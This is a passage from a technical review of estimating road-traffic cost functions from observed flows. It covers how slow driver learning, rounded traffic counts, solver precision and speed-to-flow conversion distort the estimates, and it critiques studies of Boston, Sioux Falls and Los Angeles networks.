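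An analyst with real data has to compute ε and γ from the estimated costs, so the bound gives the distance to the fitted model's equilibrium, which may not be the real equilibrium. The bound can still help detect a fit whose gap is small because its estimated costs are flat. In the table of six noisy observations, knowing the free-flow times reduced the sum of gaps from 90 to 38.2. But γ fell from 0.75 to 0.27, and the bound for the average gap rose slightly, from 4.5 to 4.8.

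The bound may be uninformative for BPR functions. When β is above 1, these functions have zero slope at zero flow, so there may be no positive γ on a network where some links can be empty.

### Traffic that is still adjusting

Random errors in the counts tend to cancel, but drivers who are slow to change their habits shift the counts in one direction. Suppose road 2 has recently reopened, and at each demand road 1 still carries one unit more than it would in equilibrium. The counts on road 1 are then 9, 11 and 13, and regressing them on demand gives b₂ = 0.5 and Δ = 7.5. The analyst would conclude that road 2 is 1.5 minutes worse than it is, and averaging over more mornings would not remove this error while the habit lasts.

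Slow reactions to changes in demand affect the estimated slope. Suppose demand varies around 18 and traffic makes only half the adjustment equilibrium requires. Road 1 then carries 9, 10 and 11 units at the three demand levels instead of 8, 10 and 12. The costs b₂ = 0.2 and Δ = 8.4 fit these flows exactly, with no gap on any day. If road 2 is then widened, the analyst would predict a flow of 9.3 on road 1 at a demand of 18, but the flow would eventually settle at 8.4.

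Researchers disagree about whether traffic ever reaches equilibrium. In *Learning Dynamics, Estimation and Control In Congestion Games*, Krichene, Thai and Bayen (2017) state that the system "does not operate at equilibrium" and that prediction and control need a realistic model of how drivers learn.

*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for treating equilibrium as an approximation. In its model, travellers learn about the average delays on the roads only from their own trips. An unfamiliar route may be slower today, but trying it provides information for later trips, so patient travellers experiment more. An impatient traveller may settle on a slower route for good after a few bad trips on the faster one. Fudenberg and He prove that the long-run traffic pattern approaches Wardrop equilibrium as travellers become more patient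 and remain on the network longer.

The main step in the proof is to show that a patient traveller's average loss, compared with always taking the best route, becomes small whatever the true delays are. This has to hold for all possible delays at once because the delays depend on what the other travellers do, and so on their patience. The losses of all travellers add up to the equilibrium gap, which connects this result with the bound above. The result requires some conditions on travellers' initial beliefs. It also describes only a limit, so we can't use it to predict how close to equilibrium commuters will be after two years in the same job.

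### Estimating how drivers learn

Wu and colleagues estimate the adjustment process. Their model of day-to-day learning, introduced earlier, has three unknowns: the fraction η by which drivers' cost estimates move towards the latest actual costs each day, the logit sensitivity θ, and the probability ρ that a commuter doesn't travel on a given day. The method uses travel times as data, so it doesn't estimate cost functions, but an analyst can use it to check whether traffic has settled enough to estimate them.

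The identifiability condition given earlier requires at least three days of data. For example, suppose drivers start with no preference, and road 1 is 3 minutes slower than road 2 on days 1 and 2. Drivers then believe the difference to be 3η minutes on day 2 and 3η(2 − η) minutes on day 3. If road 1's share is 50% on day 1, 35% on day 2 and 25% on day 3, its log-odds are about −0.6 on day 2 and −1.08 on day 3. Their ratio is 1.8, so 2 − η = 1.8 and η = 0.2. The day 2 figure then gives θ = 1. The first two days alone would determine only the product ηθ, so a smaller η with a larger θ would fit them equally well.

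This condition makes the parameters identifiable in principle. The estimates approach the true values with more days of data only if costs keep changing in informative ways. If costs become constant, drivers eventually have nothing left to learn, and further days add little information. Equilibrium data are therefore poorly suited to estimating learning, although they are good for estimating costs.

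Wu and colleagues can also estimate any opinions drivers had of the routes before the first day, though only as differences between routes. This requires that the cost differences are not all zero and do not grow or shrink by a constant factor from day to day.

If all drivers share the same parameters, the method does not need to follow them individually, because daily counts of how many took each route contain all the information about η, θ and ρ. Link counts are generally not enough, since different route flows can produce the same link counts. If the parameters differ between drivers, route counts still give roughly the right averages but understate how much the parameters vary. In one simulation, the true standard deviation of the (transformed) learning rates was 0.5, and the estimate was 0.48 from individual records and 0.22 from route counts.

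Wu and colleagues also fitted their model to data generated by a different model, in which drivers gradually switch from higher-cost to lower-cost routes. With enough days of data, the fitted model still predicted later choices reasonably well. They conclude that a good fit doesn't prove that travellers learn in the way the model assumes.

A laboratory experiment by other researchers provided a sharper test. Participants chose routes on a network like Braess's, where one link had a cost of 20 with a probability of 20% and a cost of 1 otherwise. When they had to commit to a route at the start, the model explained most of the day-to-day variation. The fit improved when the model allowed for initial beliefs. Participants seemed to begin with a perceived cost 1.42 higher for the route with the uncertain link, which may reflect caution about risk. When they learned the link's cost during the trip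 and could change route, the model fitted much worse, especially on days when that cost was high. The model doesn't include decisions made during a trip, which drivers with navigation apps make all the time.

A second experiment compared human participants with software agents on a route of four successive segments. The estimated learning rate was clearly higher for OpenAI's GPT-4o than for people, and lower for the older GPT-3.5. It was unclear from the data whether agents trained by reinforcement learning had a higher or lower rate than people. Wu and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the method and warn against generalising from them.

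The field data come from vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, during the evening peak from March to May 2022. Wu and colleagues selected three origin–destination pairs with clearly different routes. For one pair, from the university hospital to a motorway interchange, the trip took an average of 11.0 minutes by highway and 11.9 through the city centre. The estimated learning rate across the three pairs was 0.024. At that rate, a belief takes about 29 days of observations, or nearly six working weeks, to move halfway to a new cost.

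The learning rate is so small that these commuters may not have been learning at all. Wu and colleagues treated the rate as negligible if initial beliefs would take longer than the 66-day study to lose half their weight. They put the probability of a faster rate at over 83%, which is fairly good evidence of learning but leaves a real chance that the commuters learned almost nothing.

An analyst who assumed these drivers were in equilibrium could badly misestimate costs. The vehicles in the sample took the highway 2.2 times as often as the local route. With the estimated θ of 0.39, this ratio implies that the highway was 2.0 minutes faster, but the measured advantage was only 0.9 minutes. In the model, initial beliefs account for much of the difference, since commuters initially believed the highway was 2.4 minutes better. They may also prefer it for reasons other than time, such as fewer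 traffic lights, which an equilibrium analysis would rightly include in its cost. With only about three observed travellers a day on this pair, the data can't easily separate the effect of initial beliefs from that of such preferences.

The estimate of ρ, 0.61, suggests that commuters stayed at home on most weekdays, but it depends on the assumed number of commuters. At most ten vehicles appeared on this pair on any day, so Wu and colleagues set the number of potential travellers to ten. A larger number would have given a higher ρ.

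Slow learning also limits what toll experiments can show. Wu and colleagues note that an evaluation soon after a toll begins may understate its eventual effect. In the two-road example, a toll of 1.5 minutes shifted one unit of traffic, which implied that b₁ + b₂ = 1.5. If only a fifth of that shift has happened when the detectors count the traffic, the same calculation gives 7.5, and both roads will seem five times as sensitive to congestion as they are.

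## Rounded flows

Even when detectors count perfectly and traffic is in equilibrium, an analyst may see only figures that highway agencies have rounded. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Project Traffic Forecasting Handbook* (2014) tells forecasters to round estimated and forecast volumes to reflect their uncertainty. Volumes below 1,000 are rounded to the nearest 10, those from 1,000 to 9,999 to the nearest 100, and larger ones to the nearest 1,000. Āpōpō, a New Zealand association of infrastructure asset managers, describes a finer rule for average daily traffic, with steps of 10, 25 and 100. It warns that steps of 1,000 make growth hard to see, because the published figure stays the same for a few years and then jumps.

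Unlike random error, rounding error is a fixed function of the true flow. A flow of 8.3, rounded to the nearest unit, becomes 8 every time, so the average of a hundred such readings is still 8. Rounding error is also bounded, which random error seldom is. If the reading is 8, the true flow is between 7.5 and 8.5.

The jumps that hide growth also distort cost estimates, because the analyst infers costs from changes in flow. In the two-road example, raising demand from 12 to 13 increases the flow on road 1 from 8 to 8.33, but the rounded count stays at 8, as if all the extra traffic had taken road 2. Raising demand from 13 to 14 increases the flow to 8.67, and the count jumps to 9, as if all the extra traffic had taken road 1.

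### The range of costs that fit

Suppose the analyst knows the demands exactly, and the rounded counts on road 1 are 8 at a demand of 12 and 10 at a demand of 18. The true flow rose by at least 1 (from 8.5 to 9.5) and at most 3 (from 7.5 to 10.5), so the share s of the 6 extra units of demand that takes road 1 is between 1/6 and 1/2. Since b₂/b₁ = s/(1 − s), the data allow any ratio of the slopes from 0.2 to 1, where the true value is 0.5.

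Demands that are further apart give a narrower range. Between demands of 12 and 24, the flow on road 1 rises by 3 to 5 units, so s is between 1/4 and 5/12 and b₂/b₁ is between 0.33 and 0.71. Adding the count at a demand of 18 doesn't narrow these ranges. With straight-line costs, the flow at 18 is the average of the flows at 12 and 24, so if those flows round to 8 and 12, the flow at 18 must already lie between 9.5 and 10.5.

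If the demands of 12 and 18 are also rounded to the nearest unit, their difference could be anything from 5 to 7, and the range for b₂/b₁ widens from 0.2–1 to 0.17–1.5. Demand figures can also be rounded in unusual ways. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *CTPP 2000 Status Report* (2004) describes a set of commuting tables from the 2000 census in which zero stayed zero, values from 1 to 7 became 4, and larger values were rounded to the nearest multiple of 5. The Census Bureau rounded totals separately, so a table with entries of 6, 14, 8, 8 and 3 showed a total of 40, although its rounded entries added up to 43.

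This rule also introduced a bias. The census had asked only a sample of people about commuting, and each respondent in a city typically stood for 5 to 20 people. Nonzero values up to 7 were therefore mostly near the top of the range, and replacing them with 4 made them too small. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the published number of workers was 420,875, while the rounded figures for 1,124 small zones added up to 420,757. The difference is trivial for the total, but for motorcycle commuters the two figures were 235 and 219. A demand table for a road network has many small entries, so it is more exposed to this bias than a county total. (The tables for 2017–2021 use synthetic records to protect confidentiality, according to the methodology report from CTPP, the programme that produces them.)

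### When averaging helps

Averaging repeated counts can reduce rounding error if the flow varies a little from day to day before rounding. Take demands of 13 and 17, where the true flows on road 1 are 8.33 and 9.67. Suppose the flows vary around these values with a normal distribution, and the analyst averages a very large number of rounded counts at each demand. A direct calculation gives:

| Standard deviation of daily variation | Average counts | Estimated b₂ (with b₁ = 1) |
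|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 8.20, 9.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 8.33, 9.67 | 0.50 |

More variation gives a better estimate here, because the proportion of mornings when the flow rounds up to 9 shows how close the true flow is to 8.5. Without any variation, the estimate is twice the true value no matter how long the analyst collects data.

In *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements*, Phillips, Toman and Estler (2008) studied this effect in instruments with a digital display. They found that when the noise has a standard deviation below about half a rounding step, the average of many readings approaches a fixed wrong value. The error is always towards the nearest mark on the scale. An average count of 8.20 therefore implies a true flow between 8.20 and 8.5, and an average of 9.80 implies one between 9.5 and 9.80. These limits put b₂ between 0.33 and 0.66, a range that includes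 the true value.

### Errors in the congestion term

Rounding matters more when cost rises steeply with flow. In the BPR function, the delay from congestion is proportional to (x/c)^β. With β = 4, a small relative error in x grows about fourfold, so a count that is 2% too high makes this term about 8% too high.

Larger rounding errors have uneven effects. A flow recorded as 400 after rounding to the nearest 100 could be anywhere from 350 to 450, so the true congestion term is between 0.59 and 1.60 times the computed one. If the road's capacity is 800, this hardly affects travel time, because there is little congestion either way. If the capacity is 200, the computed travel time is 3.4 times the free-flow time, but the true travel time could be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.8 times the free-flow time.

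FDOT's rule would round a volume of about 400 to the nearest 10, which keeps the congestion term within about 5% of its true value. The rounding is coarsest relative to the volume just above each threshold. A published volume of 11,000 could be anything from 10,500 to 11,500, so the true congestion term could be 17% lower or 19% higher than the one computed from the published volume.

Rounding errors that average to zero still bias the fourth power of the flow. If the true flow is equally likely to be anywhere between 350 and 450, the average of x⁴ is about 3% higher than 400⁴, so using the rounded flow slightly understates congestion on average. For a rounding step h, the correction factor is approximately 1 + h²/(2x²).

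### Missing traffic and false zeros

Rounded flows may not add up to the demand. Suppose three parallel roads carry 4.4, 4.4 and 3.2 units of a known demand of 12. The rounded counts are 4, 4 and 3, which leaves one unit missing. The equilibrium gap is the cost of the recorded traffic minus the cost of serving the whole demand on the cheapest road. If all three roads cost 18, the recorded traffic costs 198 and serving the demand costs 216, so the gap is −18, which is impossible for a flow that meets the demand. The missing unit can also hide a departure from equilibrium. If the third road cost 24 while the others cost 18, the recorded traffic would cost 216 and the gap would be zero, as it is at equilibrium.

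A different problem is that rounding a small flow to zero can make the true costs appear impossible. At a demand of 6.6, the true equilibrium is (6.2, 0.4), and the rounded counts are (6, 0). An analyst might scale both counts up by 10% to match the demand, which gives (6.6, 0). Road 2 now appears unused, so the analyst replaces the correct equation c₁(6.2) = c₂(0.4) with the inequality c₁(6.6) ≤ c₂(0). The true costs violate this inequality, because c₁(6.6) = 16.6 and c₂(0) = 16.

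If the analyst combines this inequality with an exact observation of (8, 4), b₂ must be at most 0.35. The error isn't specific to these numbers, because whenever both roads are in use and their costs increase with flow, recording road 2's remaining traffic on road 1 raises the computed cost of road 1 above the cost of an empty road 2. The census rule described above avoids these false zeros because it turns small positive values into 4.

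### Estimating costs from rounded flows

The safest approach is to use only what rounding guarantees. The following conditions can be derived directly for two roads. If the count on road 1 is 8 at a demand of 12, then

c₁(7.5) ≤ c₂(4.5) and c₁(8.5) ≥ c₂(3.5).

If the first condition failed, road 1 would already be the dearer road at a flow of 7.5, and the equilibrium flow would be below 7.5. The second works the same way at the upper limit. With b₁ = 1 and Δ = a₂ − a₁, the conditions become

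7.5 − 4.5b₂ ≤ Δ ≤ 8.5 − 3.5b₂.

These interval constraints are linear in the unknown parameters, so a linear program can find the highest and lowest values of b₂ that fit all the counts. Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider it an advantage that linear constraints describe the whole set of valid utilities, because the size of that set shows how much confidence the model deserves.

Conservation of traffic can narrow the intervals. The counts 4, 4 and 3 allow flows of up to 4.5, 4.5 and 3.5. Since the flows must add up to 12, the first two roads each carry at least 4 units and the third at least 3, which halves all three intervals. In the example with the false zero, road 1 carries at most 6.5 of the 6.6 units, so road 2 must be in use, carrying at least 0.1 units, even though its count is zero.

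The same idea extends to single-origin networks, using the node labels introduced earlier. Suppose the flow on a link is between l and u. The label at the end of the link can exceed the label at its start by at most c(u) and, if l is above zero, must exceed it by at least c(l). The true costs always satisfy these conditions, but some incorrect costs may too, because the conditions apply to each link separately. With several origins, the lower limit no longer applies to each origin's labels, because link counts don't separate traffic by origin. Like Thai's program for noisy counts, an exact method would have to treat the true flows as unknowns, which makes the problem harder to solve.

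Interval constraints don't favour any point within the consistent set. A likelihood can, if flows vary randomly before rounding. Let x* be the equilibrium flow, σ the standard deviation of the variation, and F the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of a count of n is

F((n + ½ − x*)/σ) − F((n − ½ − x*)/σ).

In the table's middle row, σ is 0.2 and about 20% of the counts at a demand of 13 are 9. An analyst who knows σ can calculate from this percentage that the true flow is 8.33. The counts at a demand of 17 give a true flow of 9.67 in the same way, and the two flows together give b₂ = 0.5 without bias. If σ is unknown, the analyst needs a third demand, such as 14. Without random variation, every parameter value in the consistent set has a likelihood of 1, and the method reduces to interval constraints.

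Such a likelihood usually has to be maximised numerically. *Accounting for Uncertainty When Estimating Counts Through an Average* (2021) gives a framework for this when the published figure is a rounded average, such as average deaths before and after a national emergency. Multiplying a rounded average by the number of periods also multiplies the rounding step. For example, if an agency publishes the average of five weekday counts to the nearest 10 vehicles, the five-day total is known only to the nearest 50.

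A simpler method is to project the counts onto the feasible flows, replacing them with the closest flows that satisfy conservation. For the counts 4, 4 and 3, this adds a third of a unit to each road and gives (4.33, 4.33, 3.33). The distance from the true flows falls from 0.60 to 0.16. Projection can't increase this distance, because the true flows are feasible and the feasible set is convex. When the rounding steps differ between links, the projection should adjust the coarsely rounded counts more.

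The kind of adjustment matters when a count is zero. Projecting (6, 0) onto a demand of 6.6 gives (6.3, 0.3), at which the true costs are 16.3 and 16.15. This is much closer to equilibrium than the (6.6, 0) that proportional scaling gives. But if the demand were 5.4 and all of it took road 1, the rounded counts would be (5, 0), and projection would put 0.2 units on road 2, which is actually empty. The result is a single corrected flow, which doesn't show how uncertain the costs are.

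The analyst could instead accept any costs whose equilibrium gap is small enough to be due to rounding. With the true slopes, a rounding error of half a unit can produce a gap of up to 1.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 6 at (8, 4), and up to 9 at (12, 12). With these limits as tolerances, b₂ can be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.69, compared with 0.33 to 0.71 under interval constraints, so the method accepts some values that the counts rule out and rejects some that fit. It is too lenient when the higher-cost road carries little traffic, because the gap multiplies the cost difference by that traffic. The limits of 6 and 9 also depend on the unknown slopes, and a fixed tolerance would accept nearly constant costs. A tolerance is the crudest of these methods, though it is easy to add to an existing gap estimator.

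### When rounding behaves like random noise

A common approximation treats rounding error as random noise that is equally likely to take any value from −h/2 to h/2, where h is the rounding step. Such noise has variance h²/12. *Sample variance of rounded variables* (2021) shows that the variance of the rounded values is then the true variance plus h²/12, if the rounding errors are uncorrelated with the true values.

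This is reasonable if the true flows vary smoothly over several rounding steps. Suppose they do, and the flow on road 2 has a variance of 10.67, as in the earlier example of regressing road 1 on road 2. Rounding only the road 2 counts to the nearest unit lowers the estimated slope negligibly, from 0.5 to 0.496. Rounding them to the nearest 4 lowers it to about 0.44. The analyst can remove most of this bias by subtracting h²/12 from the variance of the rounded counts before estimating the slope.

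This subtraction is called Sheppard's correction. According to *A new approach to Sheppard's corrections* (2010), William Sheppard's derivation requires a distribution that tapers off smoothly at both ends. The paper also notes that methods based on means and variances generally perform worse than maximum likelihood, but are useful when maximum likelihood is impractical or works poorly in small samples.

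Treating rounding errors as independent noise fails when the same flow is counted repeatedly, because every count has the same rounding error. Suppose the analyst records a flow of 8 on a hundred mornings at a demand of 13, and a flow of 10 on a hundred mornings at a demand of 17. Treating the errors as independent gives b₂ = 1 with a standard error of 0.04, but the true value is 0.5, more than ten standard errors away.

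The GUM, an international guide to measurement, recommends adding h²/12 to the variance from other sources. A competing standard, ISO 14253-2, keeps only the larger of the two. Phillips and colleagues tested both rules for a single future reading, with noise of up to one rounding step. They first estimated the noise using an object whose true size fell exactly on a mark. The GUM's intervals contained the true value 97% of the time on average, but only 75% in the worst case. Coverage fell below 94% in 13% of cases with the GUM rule and 30% with the ISO rule.

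Both rules overstated the uncertainty in the average of many readings. Under them, the uncertainty is never less than h/√12, however many readings there are, so their intervals always contained the true value but were about half a step too wide. For repeated traffic counts, using this minimum is still safer than dividing the rounding variance by the number of mornings.

### Whole drivers

Flows also move in steps when there is a finite number of drivers. Fujishima and colleagues measure flow as a share of all Q drivers, so their flows change in steps of 1/Q. In the two-road example, the split of twelve individual drivers confined a₂ − a₁ to a band instead of a line. If each driver accounts for q units of flow, the width of this band is

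(b₁ + b₂)q.

The interval constraints for a rounding step of h give a band of width (b₁ + b₂)h, so twelve drivers leave as much uncertainty as rounding to the nearest unit. With b₁ = 1, the band shrinks as follows:

| Drivers at a demand of 12 | Flow per driver, or rounding step | Width of the band at b₂ = 0.5 | Range of b₂ from demands 12 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33–0.71 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.481–0.519 |
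| 1,200 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.498–0.502 |

The two bands have the same width but different positions. With the true slopes, a count of 8 whole drivers is an equilibrium when the fluid model predicts a flow between 7⅔ and 8⅔, whereas a rounded count of 8 means a flow between 7½ and 8½. The costs also differ, because 8 whole drivers on road 1 each face a cost of c₁(8), but if 8 is a rounded count, the flow may be 8.3 and the cost c₁(8.3).

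On a busy road, rounding in the published flows has a much larger effect than the fact that drivers come in whole numbers. If an agency rounds to the nearest 100 vehicles, the band from rounding is a hundred times as wide as the band from whole drivers.

### Solver precision

Researchers often test estimators on flows from an equilibrium solver, and these flows also have limited precision. With straight-line costs and rational data, the equilibrium link flows are rational, but Bhaskar and colleagues point out that curved cost functions can make them irrational. In an earlier example, where road 2 costs 16 + x₂²/8, the road carries 4√7 − 4 ≈ 6.583 units at a demand of 18, a value that a solver can only approximate.

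Bhaskar and colleagues therefore assume only an ε-equilibrium, in which the average traveller's cost is at most ε above that of the lowest-cost route. An argument like the one for the earlier bound √(ε/γ) then shows that the error in flow on every link is at most √(KεD), where D is the total demand and, for straight-line costs, K can be 1 divided by the smallest slope. In the two-road example at a demand of 12, this bound is √(24ε). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 units requires ε to be about 0.000004 minutes, and each further correct digit in the flow requires ε to be 100 times smaller.

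Such precision is computationally feasible, because the computing time that Bhaskar and colleagues derive grows only as a power of the number of digits in ε. An analyst can get more digits from a solver by running it longer, but can't recover the digits that an agency dropped from a published count.

Fujishima and colleagues did not recover α and β exactly from noise-free Sioux Falls flows, probably because of solver error. The observed flows came from one algorithm, while their estimator used another to compute equilibria, and both algorithms stop after finitely many steps.

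A solver can cause the reverse of the false-zero problem by leaving a little traffic on a road that should be empty. At a demand of 5, road 2 is unused, so the analyst should conclude only that Δ is at least 5. If the solver leaves 0.001 units on road 2, an analyst who treats the road as used will set c₁(4.999) equal to c₂(0.001) and conclude that Δ is almost exactly 5, when it is really 6. To prevent this, the analyst can require equal costs only on roads whose flow clearly exceeds the solver's error.

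## Estimates from real road networks

Most of the tests so far used flows generated from known cost functions. On a real network nobody knows the true cost functions, so analysts can only check an estimate indirectly. They can test whether the fitted model reproduces the flows used to fit it, or whether it predicts flows and choices withheld from the fit. But observationally equivalent cost functions would do equally well on both tests, so only a comparison with measured travel times tests the cost functions themselves.

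### Turning speeds into flows

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues first applied the kernel method of Bertsimas and colleagues on a large scale, to the highways around Boston, in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks by Estimating User Cost Functions*. The regional planning organisation supplied the capacity of more than 13,000 road segments and the average speed on each for every minute of 2012, with the speeds compiled from road sensors, toll-tag readers and GPS devices in vehicles. The inverse method requires flows, so Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the speeds.

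The researchers combined 701 segments of interstate highway into a network of 8 nodes and 24 links. For each of January, April, July and October, they used four two-hour periods (morning, midday, evening and night) and a fifth category for weekends, which gave 20 scenarios. They assumed that traffic was in Wardrop equilibrium in every scenario.

The flow x on a segment with speed v, free-flow speed v0 and capacity m was

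x = 4m(v/v0)(1 − v/v0).

This formula comes from a model named after the engineer Bruce Greenshields, in which speed falls in a straight line as the number of vehicles per mile rises. If the free-flow speed is 60 mph and the capacity is 4,000 vehicles an hour, a speed of 45 mph implies a flow of 3,000. At 30 mph the flow reaches 4,000, and at 15 mph it falls back to 3,000 because the road is jammed.

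At 60 mph the formula gives a flow of zero, but a motorway can carry a lot of traffic at close to its free-flow speed. Zhang and colleagues took the 85th percentile of the observed speeds as the free-flow speed and set the flow to zero whenever traffic was faster. By definition, about 15% of the observed speeds exceed the 85th percentile, although Zhang and colleagues say this rarely happens.

After averaging the flows over the segments of each link, Zhang and colleagues adjusted them as little as possible to make the flow into every node equal the flow out of it. Every node is also an origin and a destination, so as many trips must then end at each node as begin there. That is unlikely in a morning peak, when commuters travel towards the city. In an earlier draft, they report that the adjustment was very small.

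Zhang and colleagues estimated demand from the same calculated flows. The 8 nodes form 56 origin–destination pairs, for which they listed 314 routes. They looked for route flows whose totals matched the link flows, using a form of least squares that allows for each link's day-to-day variation. But 24 link flows can't generally determine 314 route flows, so many demand patterns would have fitted equally well. The method also assumes that congestion doesn't affect route choice, so the researchers regard their peak demand figures as only a rough approximation, even though peak traffic provides the most information about congestion.

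In the earlier draft, Zhang and colleagues handled demand differently. They listed only 140 routes and fixed the share of drivers on each in advance, using a logit model based on route length. This leaves fewer unknowns but assumes part of the behaviour the cost functions are supposed to explain.

### Is the inference circular?

The formula that converts speeds into flows is already a relation between travel time and flow. When traffic is below the density at which flow peaks, it can be rearranged as

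t/t0 = 2/(1 + √(1 − x/m)),

where t is the travel time and t0 the free-flow time. The question is whether the inverse method can find anything else.

Suppose an analyst of the two-road example has no counts, only travel times. The free-flow times are 10 and 16, and the analyst takes the capacity of each road to be 10. The formula then gives these flows:

| Demand | True flows | Travel time on both roads | Calculated flows |
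|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (8, 4) | 18 | (9.88, 3.95) |
| 18 | (10, 8) | 20 | (10, 6.40) |
| 24 | (12, 12) | 22 | (9.92, 7.93) |

The rearranged formula fits the first two rows perfectly. It gives both roads a travel time of 18 at the first pair of calculated flows and 20 at the second, because the analyst calculated the flows from those times. The true cost functions are straight lines, but the analyst could not tell this from the calculated flows. More generally, if drivers equalise travel times and no road is past its peak flow, the conversion formula fits the calculated flows whatever the real relation between flow and travel time.

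In the most favourable case, the inference is circular. In practice the estimator may not recover the formula, because it doesn't use the travel times and fits the smoothest polynomial that brings the flows close to equilibrium. Averaging over segments and errors in demand also affect the result. If the estimated curve differs from the formula, drivers may care about something besides time, but these steps could equally be the cause.

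In the third row, road 1 is jammed. It takes more than twice its free-flow time, so the formula places it past its peak flow and lowers its calculated flow from 10 to 9.92, although the true flow has risen to 12. Calculated flow has risen on road 2, yet the two roads still take equally long, which no increasing cost functions can produce. Calculated total demand has grown by only 29% since the first row, although true demand has doubled. In the draft, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the "potentially critical" distinction between congested and uncongested links.

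Direct measurements suggest that the Greenshields formula describes motorways poorly. In the curve that Manzo and colleagues fitted to Danish speeds and counts, travel time is 33% above its free-flow value at the density where flow is greatest. The Greenshields formula doubles travel time at that density. The difference matters even more in moderate traffic. When a trip takes 10% longer than on an empty road, the Danish curve implies that the road is carrying about 90% of its capacity, while the Greenshields formula implies 33%. Massachusetts highways may differ from Danish ones, but probably not by enough to close this gap.

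### The recovered cost functions

Zhang and colleagues estimated one curve for each of the 20 scenarios and used cross-validation to make the estimates more reliable. The curves for the morning and evening peaks rose more steeply with flow than those for midday, night and weekends. The off-peak curves varied more from month to month than the peak ones.

They attribute the steeper curves to greater congestion at rush hour. But the cost function already takes the amount of traffic as its input, so a single curve ought to cover both busy and quiet periods. Two other reasons are likelier. Off-peak traffic provides little information about high flows, and where information is lacking the estimator tends to produce a smooth, flat curve. At the peaks, some segments are probably past their maximum flow, so the calculated flows are too low for the delays drivers experience.

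The seasonal differences are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues mention seasonal travel patterns alongside observation and modelling errors. A change in where people travel would alter the flows but not the travel time on a given road at a given flow, though snow in January could alter that time.

The study doesn't report how well the curves predict flows on withheld days or compare them with measured travel times, although the speed data would have allowed that comparison. A poor match would have been informative, though a good one would have meant little for the reason given above.

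### The price of anarchy around Boston

Zhang and colleagues used the estimated cost functions to calculate total travel time for the evening peak of Wednesday, April 11, 2012. It was 16,871 at the observed flows and 10,869 under the best routing, so the price of anarchy was 1.55. The ratio ranged from 1.23 to about 2 over the evenings of that April.

These are large values. No network with straight-line cost functions can exceed 4/3. (The study infers from the lowest value that better routing could cut travel time by at least 23%, but a ratio of 1.23 corresponds to a cut of 19%.)

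Part of the apparent saving comes from comparing different sets of trips. The observed flows came from a particular evening, but the best routing was calculated for demand estimated over the whole month. In the draft, this mismatch produced ratios below 1 on some April days, which is impossible if both totals refer to the same trips. Zhang and colleagues wrote that this was probably because they used average demand. The draft's ratio for an evening in October was 1.18.

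In the published version the ratio is above 1 on every April day, but the mismatch remains. According to its table of flows for April 11, 5,970 vehicles an hour entered node 2 and the same number left it. Under the best routing, 4,080 entered and 4,980 left. Rerouting can't change the difference between the traffic entering and leaving a node, so the two sets of flows must serve different demands. The best routing also has less traffic on 18 of the 24 links, and its link flows add up to 30% less. At least some of the time saved probably comes from leaving trips out of the calculation.

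A follow-up study by Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), *Data-driven Estimation of Origin-Destination Demand and User Cost Functions*, added state highways to the network, for a total of 22 nodes and 74 links. It used the cost functions from the smaller network and adjusted demand separately for each day to bring the predicted flows closer to the calculated ones. The price of anarchy varied more, from near 1 on some evenings to above 2.2 on others, but the April average was again about 1.5.

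Zhang and colleagues describe the two results as consistent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both studies used the same speeds, conversion formula and estimated curves. The researchers had no true demand figures for Massachusetts, so they tested the demand adjustment on Sioux Falls with a known cost function. Starting from demands up to 20% too high or too low, the method removed more than 65% of the squared error in flow, but the estimated demand moved only slightly closer to the true values.

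Using traffic from an evening in January, the follow-up also ranks the interstate links by how much improving each would reduce the potential Φ, rather than total travel time. It identifies five links as candidates for extra capacity. However, improving a link can never raise the minimum of the potential, even in Braess's paradox, where it makes every trip longer. The ranking therefore can't distinguish improvements that shorten trips from those that lengthen them.

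### Cars and trucks

A truck slows other traffic more than a car does, and may take longer to travel the same road. *Data-Driven Estimation of Travel Latency Cost Functions via Inverse Optimization* extends the method to several classes of vehicle. Each class has its own free-flow time on every link, and delay depends on a weighted sum of the classes' flows. In the tests, a truck counted as two cars, and its free-flow time was 10% longer than a car's.

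The test networks were Sioux Falls, the Berlin district of Tiergarten, and Anaheim in California, which has 416 nodes and 914 links. The networks were real, but the researchers generated the flows from a known curve, with cars making up 80% of demand and trucks 20%. They also gave the estimator the correct demands and weights. With suitable settings, the estimated curves were very close to the true ones, so the experiment does test the estimated cost function, though on artificial data.

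However, it hardly tests the extension to several classes. Because trucks are 10% slower on every link, the quickest route for a truck is also the quickest for a car. The weighted flows are therefore exactly those of an ordinary network with 1.2 times the demand, since 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2. A harder test would include hills or narrow streets that delay trucks more than cars, so that the quickest routes for the two classes differ.

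The estimated curve also depends on how much weight each type of vehicle gets. Suppose trucks make up a fifth of the traffic everywhere and the analyst counts each as one car instead of two. The analyst would then estimate the true curve 1 + 0.15u⁴ as 1 + 0.31u⁴, because the real load on each road is 1.2 times the analyst's figure and 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the flows, because the wrong curve would fit them perfectly.

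### Commuters in Los Angeles County

Hong and Kim take the cost functions as given and estimate how commuters respond to them. Their model of Los Angeles County gives every road a BPR function with α = 0.15 and β = 4. Commuters choose a workplace, a means of transport and a route, and congestion affects all three choices.

The data are public and consist of census records of where people live and work, survey figures on how they travel, and morning counts from 1,593 freeway detectors. Hong and Kim fitted the model to 2,250 census tracts, with 1.71 million commuters and 1.2 million routes, and held back another 225 tracts. A convex program finds the equilibrium and the commuters' tastes together for given values of three scale parameters. An outer search then uses implicit differentiation to look for the scales that best predict workplaces in the withheld tracts. The search must keep the errors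 in transport shares and traffic counts at or below their starting values.

One of the scales, λ, measures how strongly route choice responds to travel time. With all three scales set to 1, as in the uncalibrated model, the coefficient of travel time in the choice of transport was 0.618, which would mean that commuters prefer slower means of transport. After calibration, the coefficient was −0.305, so an extra hour of travel time lowers the odds of choosing a given means by 26%.

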